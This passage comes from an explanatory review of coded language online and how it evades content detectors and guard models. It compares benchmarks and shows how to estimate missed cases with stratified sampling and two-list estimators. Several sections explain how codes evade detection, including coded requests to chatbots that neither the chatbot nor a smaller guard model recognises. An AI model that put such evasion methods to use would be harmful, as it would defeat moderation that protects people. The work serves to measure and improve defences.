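| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.71 | 77% | 10% |
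| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.62 | 0.75 | 72% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.66 | 0.72 | 80% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | No | 0.53 | 0.68 | 67% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.71 | 73% | 10% |

GPT-5.4 gained the most, with the share of posts it classified correctly rising from 78.5% to 84.3%. It raised more false alarms, but most of its additional flags were correct. For Sonnet 4.6, extra false alarms nearly offset the extra correct detections, so accuracy rose by only one percentage point. DeepSeek V4's accuracy rose by three points without an increase in false alarms.

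The researchers also tried four earlier taxonomies, each made for a narrower purpose. All three models were less accurate with two of these taxonomies, one based on Chinese nicknames for people and the other on self-censorship on TikTok, than with no taxonomy. A partial list may lead a model to treat anything not on it as uncoded. Firoozfar and colleagues conclude that a taxonomy helps only if it covers enough mechanisms.

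The paper's own check suggests that coverage is only part of the explanation. Removing the description of any one class from GPT-5.4's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Removing the one for other languages and scripts lowered it by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts. But only 10 of the 2,000 posts contained a code of that class, so most of the new errors were on posts where the missing description was irrelevant. Evidently, a change to the prompt can shift accuracy by about two points for reasons unrelated to the mechanism described. The gains for Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 are about that size, so they are weak evidence that knowledge of the mechanisms helped those models.

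A test on 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews from Google Maps gives the taxonomy more support. In such reviews, "newspaper eat" can mean "not tasty", presumably because the Chinese word for newspaper sounds like "not good" said quickly. Adding descriptions raised the share of coded reviews flagged from 17% to 42% for GPT-5.4, from 54% to 79% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 12% to 26% for DeepSeek V4. In this test, even the partial taxonomies beat the plain prompt. The rates without descriptions may be low partly because the instructions limited the search to codes for sensitive or restricted content, and a model could reasonably decide that a complaint about food is neither.

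### Keeping each keyword on one side of the split

For comparison, Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the posts themselves, one using word frequencies and the other short strings of characters. Splitting the posts randomly into training and test sets would have made the task too easy. If 15 posts contained "unalive", a common substitute for "kill", and 12 of them landed in the training set, a classifier could catch the other three by memorising the word. Its score would not show how well it handles substitutes it has not seen.

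The researchers therefore grouped the posts by source keyword and divided the groups, without splitting any, into five parts. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test, so no classifier was tested on a keyword it had trained on. Kim and Kang's separate scores for new names follow the same idea. The classifiers were right 68.1% and 68.4% of the time. Labelling every post "not coded" would have been right 55.2% of the time, so the classifiers had learned something beyond individual keywords, though not much.

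The language models scored more than ten points higher, but they didn't face the same handicap, because they had trained on huge amounts of web text in which people discuss and explain "unalive". Their lead may come from better use of context, having seen the codes in training, or both. Testing the models on codes that appeared after their training ended would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could also invent a code, use it in several realistic posts, and check whether the model can work out what it means.

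### Codes that nobody has listed

The recall figures also cover only codes that the researchers were able to find. They took some posts at random and selected the rest for containing a term, or a phrase close to one, from a list of likely codes based on earlier studies and a pilot search. A code missing from that list could enter the data only through the random sample or by appearing in the same post as a listed one. The annotators then had to recognise it, and any code they missed doesn't count against the models. GPT-5.4's recall on unknown codes could therefore be much lower than the reported 0.62.

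Sampling by listed terms also makes codes far more common in the sample than in ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 with descriptions flagged 77% of coded posts and 10% of the others. At those rates, if 1% of posts on a platform were coded, about 7% of the model's flags would be correct. Even a correctly flagged post may be harmless, because people also use codes to keep filters from removing posts about their own illness or abuse. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a first screen, with people or other models judging intent and harm.

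*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system could find coded terms that weren't already on a list. It studied dog whistles, expressions that seem innocent to most people but carry a second, often hateful meaning for an in-group. "Cosmopolitan" can mean a cocktail, or it can be a slur on multicultural intellectuals. Their system receives a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and has to find the rest.

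Older methods, which look for words that occur in similar contexts to the known codes, did very badly. The best word-similarity model reached an F-score (weighted towards precision over recall) of 5.9% on Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, and no more than 2.5% on collections from Gab and Twitter. The paper's system finds posts that resemble those with known codes, then uses a language model or a keyword extractor to pick candidate terms. It scored 2 to 20 points higher.

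For these scores, a candidate counts as correct only if it matches an entry in a reference list, which for Gab and Twitter is a hand-made list of about 340 dog whistles. A system that found a real dog whistle missing from the list would lose points for it. The test therefore measures how well a system rediscovers codes that experts already know, and may understate how well it finds new ones.

### Dialect and youth slang

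A detector that wasn't trained on a dialect can misread it as easily as coded language, even though the dialect's speakers usually aren't hiding anything. Singlish, the everyday speech of Singapore, mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil and has its own slang. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a small classifier for Singlish that the Singapore government now uses. On a Singlish benchmark, the classifier had an F1 of 88.1%, while six moderation systems from large companies scored between 55.2% and 69.6%.

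Some of that lead may come from differences in policy, since the benchmark follows Singapore's categories of harm and the other systems have their own. In a second comparison, the researchers removed this difference by keeping the classifier and labelling scheme the same and changing only the training texts. Training on comments from Singaporean forums gave an average F1 of 80.3%, training on public English datasets gave 45.3%, and training on both gave 81.5%. The public datasets also differed from the forum comments in subject and genre, so dialect may not account for the whole gap.

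The shortfall seems to come mostly from the training data, not the size or design of the models. Llama Guard 3 scored 55.2% on the Singlish benchmark as released, and 89.8% after further training on Singlish. But when Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations of their Singlish comments, made by a language model, to the training data, scores on Tamil fell. They suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity.

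LionGuard 2 still did worst in Tamil on a test of 391 cases that native speakers wrote in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It classified 85.5% of the Chinese cases correctly, 79.5% of the Malay ones and 40.7% of the Tamil ones. Overall accuracy on this test is less informative than it looks, because 309 of the 391 cases are harmful. A system that flagged everything would have been right 79% of the time, more often than any of the six systems tested.

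Language can vary as much by age as by region. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) compared how well different groups understood 100 expressions used by people born since 2010. They tested whether people knew each expression's basic meaning, how context changes that meaning, and when the expression might be harmful. For example, "let him cook" can encourage a skilled player or mock a hopeless one.

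| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young people aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 12 professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| 18 parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Four language models | 58–68% | 42–56% | 33–42% |

The moderators and the models usually identified the rough meaning of an expression but missed most of its harmful uses. Results were worse for newer expressions, and parents understood only 31% of those less than three months old.

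The young people probably do understand these expressions better than the models, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests. They helped set the correct meanings used for scoring, and they saw screenshots of the expressions in use, whereas the models were given each expression on its own. The models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also several generations old. Newer models have probably learned these expressions, though teenagers may now use different ones.

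Detectors can also flag harmless language. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that false alarms were 23% more frequent for expressions common among minority youth. Members of a community don't always agree on what should be flagged. Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that automated moderation fails to capture how much attitudes to such words vary between and within communities.

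### Who understands messages from a cybercrime chat?

Slang and deliberate concealment occur together in criminal communities. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) started with 1.28 million messages from Discord, a chat platform. Yamato Kawaguchi and colleagues had collected them in 2023 for an earlier study, from 55 servers found with keywords such as "scam". One researcher on the 2026 paper picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand. For 92 of these, a standard database of English words lacked the relevant meaning of at least one term. Wiktionary, which volunteers update continually, also lacked it for 73.

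Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each of the 100 messages meant. On average, they interpreted 2.7 correctly when they saw only the message, 5.3 when they also saw the 20 messages before and after it, and 62.7 when they could read the channel's whole history, search the web and consult a language model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B interpreted 37 correctly without context and 58 with the surrounding messages.

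Given 40 neighbouring messages, the model did almost as well as people who had done research, and far better than people with the same 40 messages. But the comparison favours the model in some ways. The students were interpreting English slang while working in Japanese, and had no special knowledge of cybercrime. They also produced the reference answers, by discussing their final interpretations and having a security expert review the result. This should raise their own final scores, and it may also raise the scores of language models, because the students had used one along the way.

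The model could often read words with digits in place of letters, such as "m3th0d", but it failed when a code also made sense literally. One message used the name of an ordinary food to refer to child abuse material, and the model interpreted it as a remark about food. Similarly, in "How much djs left?", "djs" meant the Australian department store David Jones, but the model guessed that it had to do with discounts. Such interpretations are fluent and sensible, so nothing in them shows that they are wrong. People also have trouble recognising when their interpretations are wrong. The students were, on average, almost as confident in their wrong interpretations (75.8%) as in their right ones (78.5%).

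Okatsu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult messages, so these figures don't measure how much of the traffic is unintelligible. The task was also harder than detection, because a guard model could flag a message as suspicious from the surrounding conversation without knowing what "djs" stands for. But adding the channel's history improved the results greatly, which suggests that a detector limited to single messages lacks much of the evidence it needs.

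### How far can a code drift?

In principle, a sender could evade any text detector by replacing every telling word. What prevents this is the audience, who still have to understand the message. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the trade-off as a product. If U is the share of intended readers who understand a message and D is the chance that a detector flags it, the sender wants to maximise

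U × (1 − D)

Heavier disguise lowers D but usually lowers U as well, so a moderate disguise tends to work best for a public audience. A code can move further from ordinary language when its readers share more background. Fillies and colleagues used language models in place of human readers, so we can't tell from their experiments how much disguise people can follow, but the reasoning here doesn't depend on those experiments.

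A scammer might use plain wording, a light code or a heavy code, and might be writing either to the public or to a few friends who have already agreed on the codes.

| Wording | Chance of a flag | Public who understand | Product, public | Friends who understand | Product, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Light code | 60% | 90% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.40 |
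| Heavy code | 5% | 20% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.95 |

The light code works best for someone who wants to reach the public, and detectors also have the best chance of learning it. The heavy code is clearly best for the friends. If two people agree that "the blue umbrella" means a stolen card, a message that mentions the umbrella will be identical to one about the weather. Training a detector on other people's codes would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information. One message in the Discord study came close to this, because nobody could establish what "rw" meant in "Lemme google rw", even with the full history and a web search.

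Private codes are easier to detect when a group admits new members, because it must explain the codes to them somewhere. Repeated use of a word in odd contexts can also reveal a code. Both kinds of evidence are found outside the coded message, in the history of a channel or account. Two people who agree on a code in person and use it only once may leave no evidence to detect.

Requests to a chatbot are a special case because the chatbot has to decode them to answer. If "umbrella" stands for a stolen card, a chatbot that takes the word literally can't explain how to use the card. The user has to choose a code the model can already decode or explain the code in the conversation, where a detector that processes the whole conversation can find the explanation. The need for the model to decode the request favours activation probes, which worked on encoded text in the earlier experiment once the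 model could decode it. A separate guard model that is smaller or older than the chatbot may be unable to decode the same request.

That protection disappears when the chatbot can do the task without understanding the code. For example, a user could ask it to polish an advertisement for blue umbrellas or translate a message about them. If the chatbot didn't know what the umbrellas stand for, the hidden meaning would not trigger a refusal, and a probe could not detect it.

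## How can missed cases be counted when no one knows all the wordings?

A benchmark's recall figure holds only for its own mix of wordings, so a detector's recall in real traffic can be much higher or lower. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own test of a guardrail, in which 11 of the 29 cases were written to evade the guardrail's published list of patterns. The 69% recall helps show which kinds of violation the guardrail misses, but not how often it misses them in practice.

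An operator who checks only the flagged messages in real traffic can measure the detector's precision but not its recall, because every miss is among the unflagged messages.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many cases a filter misses either. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words typical of toxic comments. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly.

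The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) also requires precision and recall, but its instructions don't explain how to estimate recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures, for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, which is possible only if violations are at most about 1% of items. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements. Such figures are hard to interpret without a common method.

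### Reviewing what the detector let through

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 messages and flags 2,000. Reviewers check a random 500 of the flagged messages and find that 80% are harmful, so the detector has caught about 1,600 harmful messages. They also check a random 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged messages and find 2 harmful ones. Each reviewed message stands for about 200 unflagged ones, so there are about 400 misses:

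recall ≈ 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 0.80

But this estimate depends on just two messages. If there were 1,440 misses, reviewers would find two or fewer about 2.5% of the time, and if there were only 50, they would find two or more equally often. The 95% interval for the number of misses therefore runs from about 50 to 1,440, and recall could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.97. The review of flagged messages adds little uncertainty, since its result is compatible with a precision of about 76% to 83%.

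The usual shortcut for calculating an interval assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. Here it would give a range from −150 to 950 misses, with an impossible lower end and an upper end that is far too low. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested such methods for lawyers searching huge collections for documents relevant to a case. The bell-curve method's intervals often contained the true recall less frequently than they should. Webber recommends estimating the plausible numbers of relevant documents separately for the retrieved and unretrieved sets, then simulating the recall they imply.

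Small samples also tend to make recall look better than it is. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among 100,000 others, so its recall is 0.25. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, the estimate averages 0.31. About one time in twenty, they find no missed documents, and the estimated recall is 1. Webber points out that this bias gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to review fewer documents.

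When misses are rare, estimating their rate precisely takes many reviews. Wei and colleagues calculate that if 1 in 1,000 unflagged items is a violation, reviewers must check about 96,000 random items to estimate that rate to within 20%. In the example above, the rate is 1 in 2,500, so the same precision would take nearly 200,000 reviews.

### Looking harder where misses are likely

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the unflagged messages into groups, called strata, and checking a larger share of the suspicious ones. Suppose a second score marks 20,000 of the 998,000 unflagged messages as suspicious. Reviewers check 1,000 of these and find 15 harmful ones, which implies about 300 misses. They spend their other 4,000 reviews on the remaining 978,000 messages and find no harmful ones. With 1,600 harmful messages caught and about 300 missed, the estimated recall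 is now 1,600 / 1,900, or about 0.84.

Harmful messages could remain among the 978,000 even though 4,000 reviews found none. If a share p of the messages were harmful, the chance of finding none in n reviews would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 978,000 messages could therefore contain about 730 misses (3/4,000 × 978,000), in which case recall would be only 0.61. This calculation also uses 300 as the exact number of misses in the suspicious group, although the 15 finds are compatible with anything from about 170 to 490.

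Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group. If reviewers checked 20,000 of those messages instead of 4,000 and still found no missed cases, the bound would fall to about 150 misses and recall at that bound would rise to 0.78.

Checking a larger share of the suspicious messages doesn't bias the estimate as long as each miss found is weighted correctly. A suspicious message has a 1 in 20 chance of review, so each miss found in that group counts as 20. A miss found in the large group would count as about 245. In general, a harmful message with chance π of review adds 1/π to the count if reviewers check it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds π × 1/π = 1, the correct count for one miss.

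This works even if the second score is poor. Wei and colleagues say that a bad classifier can waste reviewers' time but can't bias the result, because people make the final decisions. With a good classifier, the method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in their experiments on news comments.

They also used it to estimate what share of personal attacks moderators remove in six Reddit forums. Recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These are upper limits, since the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. The published intervals, 9–11% and 81–86%, look too narrow for 400 labels per forum. The paper's figures for how many labels a given precision requires imply intervals of roughly 8–13% and 76–93%. The difference between the two forums is still large, though the legal advice moderators also remove many comments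 for being off topic.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous version of this method, which Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content, so a post seen 10,000 times counts 10,000 times as much as a post seen once. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. For three policies, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

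When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate.

Coded messages are likely to be among those rare finds with enormous weights, because existing safety models will probably give low risk scores to any code they don't recognise. Pinterest's method adds a small constant to every score so that every post has some chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. But it is unbiased only on average over many samples, and most individual samples may contain no coded posts. Even in the simpler example with two groups, if 500 coded messages were hidden among the 978,000, reviewers who checked 4,000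 would find none about 13% of the time. Operators who worry about codes should select a good part of the review sample purely at random.

### Can language models do the reviewing?

Pinterest can afford a daily measurement because a language model labels the sampled posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But even a small rate of false positives can ruin an estimate of something rare. If θ is the true share of violations, r the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate, the measured share is

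θ′ = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose a language model with r = 90% and f = 0.1% labels all 998,000 unflagged messages in the example, of which 400 are harmful. It correctly labels 360 of those as harmful but also mislabels about 1,000 harmless messages. The operator would count about 1,360 misses instead of 400 and estimate the detector's recall at 0.54 instead of 0.80. If the labeller had no false positives, the operator would count 360 misses and estimate recall at 0.82, a much smaller error in the opposite direction.

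With r and f known, the error is easy to correct:

θ = (θ′ − f) / (r − f)

But f is itself the rate of a rare event. By Wei and colleagues' calculation, measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 20% takes about 96,000 human labels. Even then, the corrected number of misses could be off by more than 200 in either direction. Having people recheck every message that the model labels harmful takes far fewer labels, only about seven for a random sample of 5,000 unflagged messages. Rechecking removes the false positives but doesn't find the harmful messages that the model missed.

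Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers with a single trained human reviewer, using experts' labels as the standard. The table gives the differences in percentage points for two policies.

| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False-positive rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False-positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
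| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three language-model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The models' recall differed by 18 points on one policy and 16 on the other, so switching labellers could be mistaken for a change in the traffic. A majority vote of three models came close to one human reviewer, with an F1 1.8 points lower on policy A and 0.6 points lower on policy B. The false-positive rates here differ by whole percentage points, which would make any estimate of rare violations unreliable if the same rates applied to ordinary posts. They probably don't, because expert-labelled sets tend to include many borderline cases.

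Combining votes from several models corrects mistakes only if the models make different ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The nine votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes. If no model in a panel recognizes a code, adding more models of the same kind won't help.

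### Two detectors as two lists

The two-list estimator, which earlier gave the number of unrecorded names for a disease, also seems to offer a way to estimate the number of missed cases without reviewing unflagged messages. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes its use with two inspectors who check the same items for defects, which is similar to having two detectors screen the same messages.

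Suppose reviewers confirm that detector A caught 800 harmful messages and detector B caught 700, including 560 that A also caught. Using B's catches as a test set for A gives an estimated recall of 560 / 700, or 80%. If A's 800 catches are 80% of all the harmful messages, the estimated total is 800 / 0.80 = 1,000.

But that test set contains only messages that B could catch. Suppose there are 500 more harmful messages in a code that neither detector recognises. They don't change the three counts or the estimate, but the true total is 1,500 and A's recall is 0.53. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains that the estimator assumes every case has some chance of appearing on each list. These 500 messages violate that assumption because they have no chance of appearing on either list.

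Detectors don't have to be completely blind to the same messages for the estimate to fail. As with easy and hard disease names, the estimated total is too low if both tend to miss the same ones, so the estimated recall is too high. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that makes this precise. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful messages, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

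share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The misses are independent when ρ = 0. The table shows what the same counts of 800, 700 and 560 would imply for other values of ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful messages in all | A's true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 0.28 | 1,150 | 0.70 |
| 0.39 | 1,270 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 1,500 | 0.53 |

The last row is the case with 500 coded messages. The middle rows use correlations from real models. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between probes on pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true, and 0.25 between the models' own answers. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. None of these models was detecting harmful messages, so the middle rows are only a rough guide.

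Guard models trained on the same data are likely to miss the same cases. Many are trained on the same few public collections, such as WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, which *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes as popular. Newer collections often reuse older ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that 18.6% of its data overlaps in meaning with BeaverTails because both draw on an earlier collection called HH-RLHF, but its overlap with two other collections was only 5–6%. Even two collections with no text in common can lack the same code, and a new or private code is probably missing from both.

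Using models from different companies reduces the problem only a little. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. More capable models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

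Correlations between models' errors can also look worse than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper lists overlapping training data as the first possible explanation. But when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation would exist even if the models shared no training data. In a security task in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models raised 37 distinct false alarms, of which one came from two models and the rest from one model each. The researchers didn't compare misses, which they considered too hard to study because a model that misses something usually leaves nothing to examine.

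Some shared errors can be found without labels by checking each model's answers for contradictions. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", both must be wrong about one of the claims. A detector that flags one wording of a request and passes an exact paraphrase has also misjudged one of them. But two detectors that pass every version of a coded message never contradict themselves, so this check would not find the 500 messages in the example.

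Epidemiologists have a better solution for lists that depend on each other, which is to make one list a random sample. To count infections in a community, they can combine voluntary test results with a random sample of residents. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) explains that the two-list estimator is valid if the random sample is drawn without regard to the other list. Everyone then has the same chance of being sampled, even if the people who volunteer for tests are unusual. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) adds that several non-random sources can first be merged into one list.

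For detectors, the second list should therefore be a random sample of all traffic. In the example with 1,500 harmful messages, about a third of the harmful messages in the sample would be coded, so A would have flagged about 53% of the harmful messages there, which is its true recall. This amounts to the random review described earlier and takes as much work. A second detector can help by marking suspicious messages for closer review, but the messages it flags can't replace the random sample.

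### When reviewers don't recognise the code

Reviewers can find coded messages in a random sample only if they understand the code. Suppose the unflagged messages in the first example contain 400 plainly harmful messages and 500 coded ones, and reviewers mistake every coded one for small talk. They will estimate about 400 misses and a recall of about 0.80, although the true recall is 1,600 / 2,500, or 0.64. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 0.80 without correcting the error.

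People can miss coded wordings even when they are looking for them. In a study by Okatsu and colleagues, graduate students understood fewer than 3 in 100 difficult Discord messages without context. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which presents a collection of coded Chinese reviews, acknowledges that some of the codes may have been missed or misread.

People who know a community can recognise more of its wordings. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) reports how researchers who work on languages with few digital resources label harmful posts. One team had feminist activists, gender studies specialists and survivors of harassment help label coded hate speech against Muslim women. Others saved effort by using automatic toxicity scores to choose which posts people would label. This works for plainly hostile posts but may remove coded ones before anyone reads them, unless some low-scoring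 posts are kept in the sample and weighted to match their share of all posts.

Expert reviewers can miss cases too. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the private vocabulary of two extremist communities, relied on researchers with years of experience of these groups. The paper notes that these researchers may know recent terms better than older ones, and that only one person labelled each dataset.

Reviewers from outside a group can also see harm where its members see none. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders more often underestimated the harm in posts about Asian people, but rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. Hiring outsiders could therefore raise or lower the estimated number of misses, depending on which group the posts are about.

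Operators can measure part of this error by planting messages in known codes among those under review. If reviewers recognise half of the planted messages, the estimate of missed coded messages should be roughly twice the number they find. This correction applies only to codes about as hard to recognise as the planted ones. Operators can't plant messages in a code that nobody at the company knows, and real messages in that code won't be counted if no reviewer understands them.

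### What to report

A useful report would give recall separately for known forms, new forms of known concepts, and new concepts, as Kim and Kang did for disease names. It would measure all three at the same false-positive rate and give an interval for every estimate. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a detector that flags 0.1% of harmless messages.

| Harmful messages | Number tested | Number caught | Recall | 95% interval |
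|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known forms | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92–97% |
| New forms of known concepts | 80 | 48 | 60% | 49–70% |
| New concepts | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15–52% |
| All | 400 | 339 | 85% | 81–88% |

The total of 85% mostly reflects known forms. The interval is so wide for new concepts that an operator should collect more examples before comparing the detector's recall on them with another detector's. These intervals assume a simple random sample. If the sample favours suspicious messages, the intervals must account for the sampling weights. If rare forms come from a specially built test set, the report should give recall on them separately from recall in live traffic.

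"New" also needs a definition, because the language model underneath a detector may already know a wording that is missing from the labelled data. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) asked a model to explain new Chinese words and had people judge whether each explanation captured the new meaning. Developers could use the same test to split the second row into wordings the underlying model understands and wordings it doesn't.

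The false-positive rate should come from live traffic as well. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly flagged more than 5% of real users' prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations carried over better to another, though not perfectly.

The false-positive rate is much easier to measure in live traffic than recall, because nearly all messages are harmless. In the first example, reviewing the flagged messages was enough to show that the detector raised about 400 false alarms among roughly 998,000 harmless messages, a rate of 0.04%. Yet in the published results that *Gate AI* (2026) compares, developers report the false-positive rate less often than any other measure.

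A small test can't establish a low rate. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports one false alarm on 238 harmless texts, or 0.42%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. On a million harmless messages, there could be between 700 and 23,400 false alarms. Reports of recall need intervals for the same reason. They should also describe the reviewers and how much context the reviewers had, because harmful messages that the reviewers didn't recognise are missing from every row of the table.
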